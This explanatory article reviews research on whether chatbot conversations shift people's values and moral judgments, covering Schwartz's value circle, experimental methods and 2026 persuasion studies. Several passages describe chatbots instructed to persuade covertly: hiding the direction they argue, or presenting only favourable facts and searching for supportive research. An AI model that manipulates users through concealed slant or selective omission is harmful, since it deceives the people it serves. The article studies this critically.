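# Whether conversations with AI systems change people's stated and expressed values

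## Values, attitudes and what would count as a change

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person writes. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People use chatbots to find facts and draft text, and increasingly to help with decisions in which two things they care about conflict. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes what people say they value, how they judge moral cases, how they describe themselves and what they write. They take most of their concepts and questionnaires from a branch of social psychology in which researchers have studied people's values, and tried to change them, since the 1960s.

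Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, describe a typical case. An employer offers someone a better-paid job in another city, but the person's partner prefers the city where they live now. The person asks a chatbot what to consider, and it lists considerations on both sides and leaves the decision open. Suppose a researcher questions this person before and after the conversation. The person may now advise a friend in the same position to go, when before they would have said to stay. They may rate success as more important on a questionnaire than they did an hour earlier. They may explain themselves in phrases that the chatbot used first. Or they may make a different choice and sign the contract.

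Each of these changes can happen without the others, and each can be explained without a change in values. The chatbot may have pointed out that the partner could keep their present job and work remotely. The advice then changes because the facts look different, even though the person gives career and relationship the same weight as before. Borrowed phrases may only reflect linguistic accommodation, in which a speaker's wording moves towards that of their conversation partner. The person may sign because the rent is due. The score may have risen only because the conversation had been about success for ten minutes.

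### Values and what people mistake for them

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the most widely used theory of values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and is a guiding principle in someone's life. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter to a person at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. Because almost everyone considers almost every value good, psychologists look mainly at value priorities, meaning how much weight a person gives each value relative to the others.

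An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as a policy or a job offer. Values influence attitudes, though not always in the way one would guess. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared more about the stability of society also expected more harm from immigration, while concern for their own safety did not predict how much harm they expected. So if a conversation makes people warmer towards immigration, their attitude has changed, but whether they now give less weight to a stable society has to be measured separately.

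A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular case, for example that an act was wrong or that someone ought to stay. People with the same priorities can reach opposite verdicts if they interpret the facts differently, and a good argument can change someone's verdict on one case without changing what they care about in general.

Self-concept is the picture people have of themselves, for instance as sociable or anxious. Seeing oneself as ambitious is different from valuing success, but the two are close in practice because of how researchers usually measure values. In the standard instrument, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits, each of a person with some goal or wish, and rate how much each portrait resembles them. Researchers infer respondents' values from these ratings, so a chatbot that altered someone's self-image could in principle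 change the ratings too.

People report their stated values on such a questionnaire. Their expressed values show in what they write, advise or choose when nobody has asked them about values. In the job case, the rating of success is a stated value. The advice to the friend and the signing of the contract may express values, but they also reflect many other things.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's original theory had ten values. The 2012 version divides the same range into nineteen narrower values and arranges them in a circle. Values sit close together if a person can pursue both in a single act, and far apart if pursuing one conflicts with the other. For example, defying an authority serves both independence and excitement, so those two are neighbours, but it violates conformity, which is far from them. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to a colour wheel, where neighbours blend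 into each other and the borders are drawn partly for convenience. The nineteen values fall into four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | Values, in order round the circle | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism | new ideas, actions and experiences |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power over people, power through resources, face | one's own interests |
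| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people, humility | order, self-restriction, avoiding change |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence as caring, benevolence as dependability, universalism as concern for all people, as protection of nature and as tolerance | the interests of others |

Three of these are border cases. Hedonism shares features with self-enhancement, face (keeping up one's public image) lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

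Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence. The job offer involves the second conflict, since pay and seniority matter to someone who values achievement and power, while the partner's wishes matter to someone who values benevolence. It also partly involves the first, since the new city offers novelty and the old one familiarity.

The circle also divides into two halves. Openness to change and self-enhancement make up the personal focus, which concerns one's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence make up the social focus, which concerns relations with others. Schwartz and colleagues place personal security in the personal half, although it belongs to conservation. Rahman and colleagues count all of conservation as social, so on their measure a person who becomes more concerned with their own safety moves towards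 social focus.

Studies have largely supported the circle as a description of how people answer questionnaires. Schwartz and colleagues tested it on 6,059 people from ten countries, most of them students, and could distinguish all nineteen values, though it remained uncertain where a few belonged on the circle. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* (2022) found that answers to the PVQ-RR from 49 cultural groups reproduced the predicted order exactly.

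### How stable values are

Psychologists usually measure stability as a correlation. For example, they might rank everyone in a sample by how much weight each person gives to power, then rank them again years later. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if the first doesn't help predict the second.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. Across the ten values, the correlation between earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, found lower correlations in a larger and more representative sample of 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start. The correlation averaged about 0.53 between consecutive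 waves of the survey and 0.44 between the first and last waves, twelve years apart. The youngest generation changed most. The correlation between a person's own rankings of the values in 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.61.

In the Dutch figures, the correlation between waves was almost the same whether they were one year apart (0.532) or three (0.525). If people's values had been drifting steadily, the correlation should have been lower after three years than after one. Much of the shortfall from 1 is therefore probably noise, since answers vary with mood, attention and how someone reads an item. This matters for experiments, because a person's score may rise from one sitting to the next without any change in their values.

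Adults' values do change, but mostly slowly. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels, one of peace activists over 18 years and one of the general population over 26, and found that values keep developing until about the age of 40. With age, people gave more weight to self-transcendence and conservation and less to self-enhancement. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 adult samples, in which people largely kept their positions relative to one another on these values, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Given these findings, it would be surprising if a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot permanently changed an adult's values.

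### The values active in one judgment

A person's ranking of values can be stable while different values guide different decisions. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes value traits, which guide a person over time, from value states, which guide a single act. The study collected reports on 13,873 actions from 374 people as they went about their lives. The ranking of values behind these actions differed substantially from that of the same people's general values, and the researchers concluded that a value state depends more on the situation than on the person's general hierarchy.

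Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, explain how such a state could affect answers to a questionnaire. A song or a film can bring pleasure to mind as a value, even for someone who does not usually care much about it, because memory links the two. If asked about their priorities right then, that person will probably rate pleasure higher than on another day. Some psychologists go further and hold that people rebuild their priorities for each issue. In one web experiment, participants rated environmental protection and economic gain in scenarios where the two conflicted. The ratings shifted with the details of the scenario, except among people who considered the two values equally important.

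The definition of value change is disputed. Researchers in the field usually count any change in how someone rates or ranks a value, then classify it as temporary or lasting. By that definition, someone who rates achievement higher for ten minutes after discussing a promotion has undergone a temporary value change. Under a stricter definition, the discussion brought achievement to mind but changed nothing about the person.

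If a conversation changes only the active values, the effect should fade once the person's attention turns elsewhere. After a change in the underlying hierarchy, the person should still give the new rating weeks later and in an unrelated setting.

In the four longitudinal studies of *The structure of intraindividual value change*, a rise in one value came with slight rises in compatible values and falls in conflicting ones. A shift that follows the circular structure of values in this way is unlikely to be pure noise. But Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, found that structure, with some deviations, in momentary states as well as in general values, so a passing shift can follow the same pattern as a lasting one.

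Temporary shifts may still matter. The person with the job offer has to answer the employer this week, and Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which the values active at the moment of choice best predicted what people chose.

### How an experiment isolates a change

Because scores vary from one measurement to the next, a before-and-after comparison of one group is weak evidence of an effect. Experimenters therefore add a control condition, a group or task that lacks the feature being tested, to show what would have happened without it. They also assign participants to conditions at random. Otherwise, people who seek out a chatbot's help with a job offer might already be leaning towards taking the job, and researchers could mistake that leaning for the chatbot's effect. With enough participants, random assignment balances such leanings across the groups, including those nobody thought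 to measure. It also accounts for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second measurement, because this happens equally in both groups.

How to interpret a difference between the groups depends on what the control condition lacks. In some older experiments, one group wrote reasons why a value was or was not important to them, while the control group wrote reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Both groups reasoned and wrote, so any difference comes from reasoning about the value. Rahman and colleagues had their control group read a fixed text by an AI system, so their comparison measures what conversation adds to reading and would miss any effect the two share.

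In chatbot experiments, the treatment is often a set of written instructions to the chatbot that the user never sees. A chatbot's persona is the character, moral position, slant or manner that these instructions give it. Rahman and colleagues, for example, instructed their chatbot to act as a thinking partner that never recommends a decision. Other experimenters compare a persona assigned to argue for a cause with a neutral one.

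Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they collect the data. At the usual threshold, chance alone produces a "significant" result one time in twenty, so a researcher who tests nineteen values separately should expect about one false positive even if no values changed. Without preregistration, the researcher could pick out that value afterwards and present an explanation for it as if it had been the hypothesis all along.

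Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, *d*, which is a difference divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants who talked with ChatGPT moved 0.429 points further towards personal focus than the control group did. The standard deviation at the start was 0.837 points, so *d* = 0.429 / 0.837 = 0.51, or about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an average person above roughly 70 per cent of the original group. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A large *d* can still come from a worthless comparison, because *d* does not show how many people took part or whether there was a control group.

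### Changing values without AI

In 1966, Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, began testing whether people would change their values if an experiment made them dissatisfied with themselves. His method became known as self-confrontation. McLellan, in a dissertation analyzing the procedure's components, lists the information participants received: their own ranking of a set of values, their peers' rankings, and an interpretation by the experimenter meant to make them notice a contradiction between their values and their view of themselves. The procedure had raised people's rankings of equality and freedom.

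Why it worked was less clear. In another dissertation, Brown rewrote the experimenter's argument. When Brown replaced "freedom" with "happiness" but kept "civil rights", participants still came to value equality more, but their attitude to civil rights did not improve over six weeks. The group whose version also left out "civil rights" did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure. Brown suspected that the mention of civil rights had made people feel selfish, and that this feeling, rather than any general mechanism of self-confrontation, caused the change. The result from the first version is also an example of a value changing without the change in attitude one would expect to follow.

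Later psychologists tried many other methods. Russo and colleagues collected 14 articles with 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019. In one, a modern self-confrontation task, 175 undergraduates saw an invented ranking of their peers' values and then wrote about why those peers might rank the top value so highly. The promoted values rose in importance and the opposite ones fell. In another, students with a mixed Chinese and Western background saw ten pictures. Western images raised the weight they gave to personal-focus values (*d* = 0.40), and Chinese images raised the weight they gave to social-focus values (*d* = 0.43), although there was no comparison group without pictures.

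Some of the experiments rest on the idea that values are truisms, which people hold because everyone around them does and have seldom had to defend. If so, asking people to list reasons for and against a value should change their ratings, and it did. Writing about a value can also help it withstand a later attack. After reading an attack on equality, students who had first written for or against it rated it as more important than students who had not (*d* = 0.57).

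The effects in the review were small to medium where the original articles reported a size. The exception was a space simulation in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days and their ratings of some values moved by about two standard deviations. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that adapting to a new situation is the most effective way to change values, but a study with four participants and no control group is very weak evidence for that. The rest of the evidence has limits too, most of which the reviewers acknowledge. Participants were mostly undergraduates, failed experiments may have gone unpublished, and almost nobody checked whether the changes lasted. One researcher who did check found that the increase remained for only three values after three months. Nearly all of the tasks also encouraged a value that the experimenter had chosen in advance, which makes them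 very different from a chatbot that lists considerations on both sides.

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) provides the best evidence that a short exercise can have a lasting effect. In three experiments, 142 undergraduates spent about 30 minutes on tasks. The treatment group read evidence on the benefits of attending to others, ticked off helpful things they had done, described a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to convince a panel that helping others is important. The control group did the same kinds of tasks about personality. Benevolence rose in the first experiment, with American participants (*d* = 0.53, in the figures of Russo and colleagues). In the second, in Israel, participants also became more willing to volunteer (*d* = 0.64). The third measured benevolence again after four weeks and still found an effect (*d* = 0.43).

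The groups were small, with 18 people each in the first experiment and 29 each in the third, so these are rough estimates. Still, four weeks is far too long for a task alone to keep an idea at the front of someone's mind, so the third experiment comes closest to showing a change in the stricter sense. Because the exercises came as a single package, the design cannot separate the effect of what participants read from the effect of what they persuaded themselves of while writing the essay.

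## Chatbots given a moral theory or a verdict to argue for

The students who wrote essays about the importance of helping others had to supply much of the argument themselves. A chatbot can make the argument for them, on whichever side it is instructed to take, and answer their objections. The first experiments on moral advice from ChatGPT were simpler. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. In the harder version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think the push is wrong, but most of those who had read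 advice in favour of the sacrifice called it right.

ChatGPT's arguments may have contributed little to its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge version of the trolley problem with 1,269 people and gave some of them only ChatGPT's verdict. With reasons, 70 per cent approved of the push after advice in favour and 27 per cent after advice against. Without reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. Advice credited to an unnamed "moral advisor" had about the same effect. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma, where every option is bad, welcome any way out.

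Those participants read a transcript and judged a single case one time. In two experiments published in 2026, people talked with the chatbot about several cases, and the researchers questioned them again two weeks later.

### Measuring two moral inclinations separately

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules, such as the rule against killing, whatever the consequences. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The chatbots might persuade people because people often suspect a human persuader of hidden motives and may suspect a machine less, but they might also fail because many people distrust moral advice from something that has no feelings.

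To see which way people moved, the researchers needed a separate score for each inclination, which ordinary dilemmas do not provide. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may object strongly to killing, or may simply not care much about the five. Process dissociation, a method psychologists borrowed from memory research, addresses this by pairing dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who cannot brake in time. A mother carrying a child has fallen in front of the car, and the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. In this version, called incongruent, swerving would break the rule against harming people but save more lives. In the congruent version, a group of children stands where the old woman stood, so swerving would break the rule and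 also kill more people.

The method assumes a simple model of how people answer. With probability U, a person decides by the outcome. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − U, the person rejects the harmful act with probability D and otherwise accepts it. In a congruent dilemma, deciding by the outcome also leads to rejection, so there are two routes to a "no":

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

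In an incongruent dilemma, deciding by the outcome leads to acceptance, which leaves one route:

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of ten congruent dilemmas and five of ten incongruent ones. Then U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The table shows what happens if a chatbot changes only this person's answers to the incongruent dilemmas.

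| Rejection rate, congruent | Rejection rate, incongruent | U (utilitarian score) | D (deontological score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the person has become more reluctant to do harm only in the dilemmas where rules and outcomes conflict. This halves U and barely changes D. D rises alone only if the person rejects harm more often in both kinds of dilemma, by the same amount. For instance, increasing the rates from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.5 leaves U at 0.4 and raises D from 0.50 to 0.83. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, concluded from this dependence that an experiment is unlikely to shift only one of the scores.

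The formula for D also gives no value for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one. For this person, U = 1 − 0 = 1, so D = 0 / 0. Under the model's assumptions, they always decide by the outcome, so their answers don't show how they would decide otherwise. Lyu and colleagues therefore had to exclude one such participant from their first study and four from their second, which is too few to matter much. But if the utilitarian chatbot had persuaded any of them to answer this way, the exclusions removed the people it influenced most and made its effect look slightly smaller.

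The scores are also noisy. When Kunnari and colleagues split the dilemmas into two halves and scored 1,010 people on each half, the estimated reliability was about 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, on a scale where 1 would mean no noise. Some people evidently don't read the dilemmas as intended, since about a quarter accepted torture even when it would only prevent damage to property. Scores this noisy are weak evidence about any one person, but group averages are more trustworthy because much of the noise cancels out.

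### Twenty dilemmas, then two weeks

In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two chatbots. Participants discussed every dilemma with it and then gave their own verdict. The discussions totaled 6,106 exchanges, or about 49 per person. Two weeks later, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas alone.

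The scores below are standardized, so that 0 is the average over all participants and sittings and 1 is one standard deviation.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological (D) | rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological (D) | outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian (U) | rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian (U) | outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

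Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot had raised the score it was built to raise, and roughly three quarters of the increase remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the utilitarian shift is more durable, since only the deontological score fell significantly between the second and third sittings. But the deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, a difference too small to support that conclusion with groups of 60 and 64 people.

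The study had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, so it cannot establish how far either chatbot moved people's judgments from what they would have been without a conversation. The gap that opened up between the two groups must still have come from the chatbots, because the groups started out almost equal and any effect of judging the same dilemmas three times should have appeared in both.

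The reuse of the dilemmas is a bigger problem for the claim about durability. Lyu and colleagues argue that people who still hold a position after two weeks have internalized it and were not merely going along with the chatbot. Two weeks is long enough for a passing mood to fade, but the third session used the same dilemmas participants had already discussed. Someone who remembered deciding that the driver should not swerve could repeat that answer without having become more of a deontologist. Including ten new dilemmas in that session would have helped to distinguish internalization from memory.

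### From dilemmas to policies

The second study included the missing control condition. Of 274 Americans, 92 discussed the dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot, 85 discussed them with the outcome-based one, and 97 judged them alone. Compared with those who judged alone, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on deontology (*d* = 0.77) and lower on utilitarianism (*d* = −0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised the utilitarian score (*d* = 0.67) but had little effect on the deontological score. Both chatbots therefore had an effect. In the first study, each chatbot had significantly moved only the score for its own theory. The second study only partly replicated this pattern, as one would expect from the objection by Kunnari and colleagues.

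Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not been about and how likely they were to vote for each. The list mixed left-wing and right-wing causes, and included free choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty, compulsory organ donation and the use of torture on terrorists. These ratings are the closest either 2026 experiment comes to testing whether a shift carries over to new questions.

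Lyu and colleagues looked for the effect with a mediation analysis. They estimated how much the chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and how much less people with higher scores agreed with each policy, holding the other variables constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect. The rule-based chatbot's indirect effect on agreement was significantly negative for ten of the eleven policies, all but the death penalty. It was −0.52 points for free choice on abortion (95 per cent interval −0.88 to −0.23), −0.44 for mandatory vaccination, −0.43 for compulsory organ donation and −0.22 for legal euthanasia. Its indirect effect on voting was significantly negative for all eleven. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effects through the utilitarian score.

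The researchers had predicted this asymmetry. People who think in rules are wary of taking part in anything that might break one. Voting for a new policy is an act, while voting against it leaves things as they are and feels safer, so more deontological thinking should produce more votes against. Greater concern for outcomes need not shift votes in one direction, because people disagree widely about what a policy would do.

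This is plausible, but random assignment covers only the first step. The second is a correlation between people's scores and their opinions, and people with high deontological scores may also differ from others in religion or temperament, which could explain their opinions. An indirect effect can also exist without any overall difference between the groups, if something else the chatbot did pushes opinions the other way. The −0.52 therefore doesn't measure the chatbot's overall effect on support for abortion rights.

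Participants may instead have got into the habit of saying no after 20 conversations in which they heard why an act was unacceptable. All 11 policies were new, so caution always meant saying no. The deontological score also rises on its own only when someone says no more often to both kinds of dilemma, including those in which the harm does no good on balance. Items worded in favour of keeping the present law would help distinguish the two explanations, because wariness of change should raise agreement with them, while a habit of refusing should lower it.

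### A chatbot that argues against the first rating

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed their chatbot to move a person's rating but gave it no theory to defend. The direction depended on what the rating was.

The participants were 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight one-sentence scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, or a judge taking a case against a friend. After each scenario, they rated how immoral the act was from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. They spoke aloud, and the chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, replied in text.

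In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario. If the first rating was above 5, it raised mitigating points, such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it raised foreseeable harm and the duties that come with a role. If the rating was 5, it chose a side at random. It was instructed not to reveal what it was doing. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about things like whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants found the chatbot that discussed the scenarios no more convincing than the neutral one. Forty-seven people rated all eight scenarios again 14 to 16 days later.

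| Condition | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later | *d* right after | *d* two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards stricter ratings | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pushed towards more lenient ratings | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The effect sizes in the table are recalculated from the published means and standard deviations, dividing each change by the pooled standard deviation of the two ratings. The published effect sizes are much larger and inconsistent. For the push towards strictness, Teng and colleagues report 1.58 right after the conversation and, two weeks later, 2.27 in the results but 2.07 in the abstract. For an index of persuasion that combines both directions, they report *d* = 0.18 right after the conversation, although the accompanying test statistic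 implies about 0.49. Even the recalculated effects are substantial for a five-minute conversation.

Teng and colleagues write that the influence grew stronger over the two weeks, though their own tests found no significant change between the second rating and the third. On the lenient side, the average fell by a further 0.17 points in that time, but the average for the scenarios in the neutral rounds fell by the same amount.

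The neutral rounds also lacked both persuasion and discussion of the scenario. Five minutes of thinking about why a manager might promote a relative could soften a harsh first reaction without any persuasion. A third kind of round, in which the chatbot discussed the scenario but took no side, would have separated the effects of persuasion and discussion.

### Regression to the mean

This chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Ratings also tend to move in those directions without any persuasion, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change the chatbot caused.

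A rating reflects a person's usual view of an act, plus some chance: their mood, a misreading, whichever detail caught their eye. Among the high ratings there will be more than a fair share that chance happened to push upwards. When the same people rate the same acts again, chance has no reason to favour the same direction, so their average falls although nobody has changed their mind. Low ratings rise for the same reason. If the two sets of ratings have the same spread, the expected second rating is

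overall mean + *r* × (first rating − overall mean)

where *r* is the correlation between first and second ratings. The lower the correlation, the further the ratings fall back. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* goes through the arithmetic with body height, the example that Francis Galton used when he described the effect in the nineteenth century. In that example, the correlation between parents' and children's heights is 0.5. Parents who are one standard deviation taller than average then have children who are, on average, only half a standard deviation taller.

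The same calculation for the Hong Kong ratings is only an illustration, because it assumes a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings. Participants' first ratings averaged 6.06 overall, and the scenarios that the chatbot pushed down started at 7.48. The expected second rating for those scenarios is therefore 6.06 + 0.8 × (7.48 − 6.06) = 7.20, and the actual rating was 6.98. Under this assumption, 0.28 of the 0.50-point fall would have happened without the chatbot, and the chatbot would account for the other 0.22.

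The expected rating depends on the correlation used. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with no chatbot in between. The correlation was 0.66, about half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Using 0.66 in the formula gives an expected rating of 7.00, which leaves almost no change to attribute to the chatbot. That correlation is too low for ratings made five minutes apart, when people still remember their first answer, but it may be about right for the two-week follow-up. The actual rating at follow-up was 6.81, about 0.2 points below what regression alone would predict.

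The evidence for the push towards strictness is stronger. The average rating started at 3.19. Regression to the mean alone would raise it to 3.76 if the correlation between first and second ratings were 0.8, or to 4.17 if it were 0.66. The actual averages were 4.44 right after the conversation and 4.67 two weeks later, though these figures come from only 26 people.

The persuasion index that Teng and colleagues use adds to the problem. In the persuasion rounds, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so a high rating that drifts down and a low one that drifts up both raise the score. In the neutral rounds, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so the same two movements tend to cancel out. The index would therefore be higher for the persuading chatbot even if that chatbot had no effect.

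*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that regression is easily mistaken for a programme's effect without an equivalent comparison group. The neutral rounds as a whole are not equivalent, because their average first rating was near the middle of the scale. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral rounds by first rating and compare them with persuasion rounds that started on the same side of the scale. Over the five minutes, high ratings fell more after persuasion than after neutral talk (*p* = 0.045), and low ratings rose more (*p* = 0.008). Neutral-round ratings did not change significantly in either group. This is a fair test, and it indicates that the chatbot had some immediate effect, though the evidence for leniency only just reached the usual significance threshold.

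The supplement is less convincing about the two weeks that followed. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings from the persuasion rounds stayed the same, which they take as proof that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the neutral ratings also means that the gap between the two groups was narrowing. The check does not compare the first rating with the third in both matched groups, which would be needed to show whether any of the chatbot's effect remained.

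The same caution applies to *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), in which more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. Any reversal would match the model's position, whether or not the model caused it, so the figure has to be compared with the number of people who would have reversed anyway. The 14 per cent in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong is a rough guide to that number, though it counts ratings over a week rather than people in one sitting.

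Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem of regression to the mean by assigning people to chatbots at random, regardless of their earlier answers. If the Hong Kong chatbot had chosen which direction to argue at random for every scenario, and not just for ratings of exactly 5, regression would have shifted ratings away from its side as often as toward it.

### Whether a changed verdict is a changed value

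Both experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments, at least in the short term. Neither experiment included questions about what people value, although the title of the Hong Kong study refers to changes in "moral values".

As with the advice about the job offer, a verdict can change because people see the facts differently, even if their values stay the same. Each Hong Kong scenario is a single sentence, which leaves plenty of room for this. The chatbot was told to bring up situational pressure, missing information and the chance of putting things right, which bear more on the facts of the case than on the participant's values. A participant who comes to think that the manager had nobody else to promote will judge him less harshly, and if they still picture the scene that way two weeks later, the lower rating will persist too. Participants' views on how severely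 to punish the wrongdoers shifted much less consistently than their ratings of immorality, which also fits this reading.

New information can change a person's verdict without changing their values. Someone who cares a great deal about fairness, and who learns from the chatbot that other employees may have lost out on the job, will give a stricter rating because they still care about fairness. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that philosophers welcome changes of mind that come from reasons and worry about those that don't. They also argue that if stable values firmly anchored people's moral judgments, people would at least judge an identical case the same way twice. People often judge the same case differently within a week, even when nobody tries to persuade them, so one changed verdict is weak evidence that their values have changed.

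The dilemma scores are better evidence because they cover many situations, and a value by definition holds across situations. A person who becomes less willing to harm one to save several in car accidents, at border crossings and in hospitals has at least changed in a general way. But Ludwig and colleagues caution that the two scores do not imply commitment to either moral philosophy, and Kunnari and colleagues cite evidence that people with high utilitarian scores are no more likely than others to believe in a duty to do the most good. The utilitarian score mainly measures willingness to accept certain harms when more people would benefit than be harmed.

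Other researchers have also left open whether people come to share an adviser's general outlook. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which an AI system advised military cadets on a single dilemma, proposes testing this by advising people on many dilemmas over a longer period. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes close to that, but it tested people on the dilemmas they had discussed, and the results on new policies depend on the mediation analysis.

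People follow ChatGPT's bare verdict as readily as a reasoned one, which makes it even harder to infer their values from their judgements. Approval of pushing a man off a bridge was 77 per cent among people who had read that it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and 23 per cent among those who had read that it is wrong. Most of that gap must come from people who would have answered the other way had they read the opposite advice. None of them had read a reason to care more about saving lives or less about killing. They may have had no firm view of the case and so taken the answer they were given.

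## Chatbots with a political slant or value frame

The chatbots in the moral experiments argued for a verdict or just stated one. A chatbot can also influence people without openly taking a side, through what it mentions and what it leaves out. Suppose a city has money left over, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the police or the schools should get it. An accurate answer that covers only burglaries and emergency response times will probably lead the resident to see the choice as a question of safety. If the answer instead covers only class sizes and the gap between rich and poor districts, also accurately, the resident will probably see a question of fairness.

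A chatbot can slant a conversation through selection (which facts appear at all), emphasis (how much room each one gets) and framing (which question the facts seem to answer). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reproduces the instructions for a chatbot that was meant to present social media as good for mental health. The chatbot was told to bring up benefits, such as support for isolated people, and never to volunteer a harm. If a user mentioned a harm, it was to acknowledge the point briefly and return to the benefits. It was also told to word its web searches to find favourable research. A chatbot could follow all of these instructions without writing a false sentence, and the user would have no easy way to see which studies it had left out.

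A value frame presents an issue as a matter of one value, such as security or equality. It could work simply by bringing that value to mind for the moment.

### Partisan chatbots

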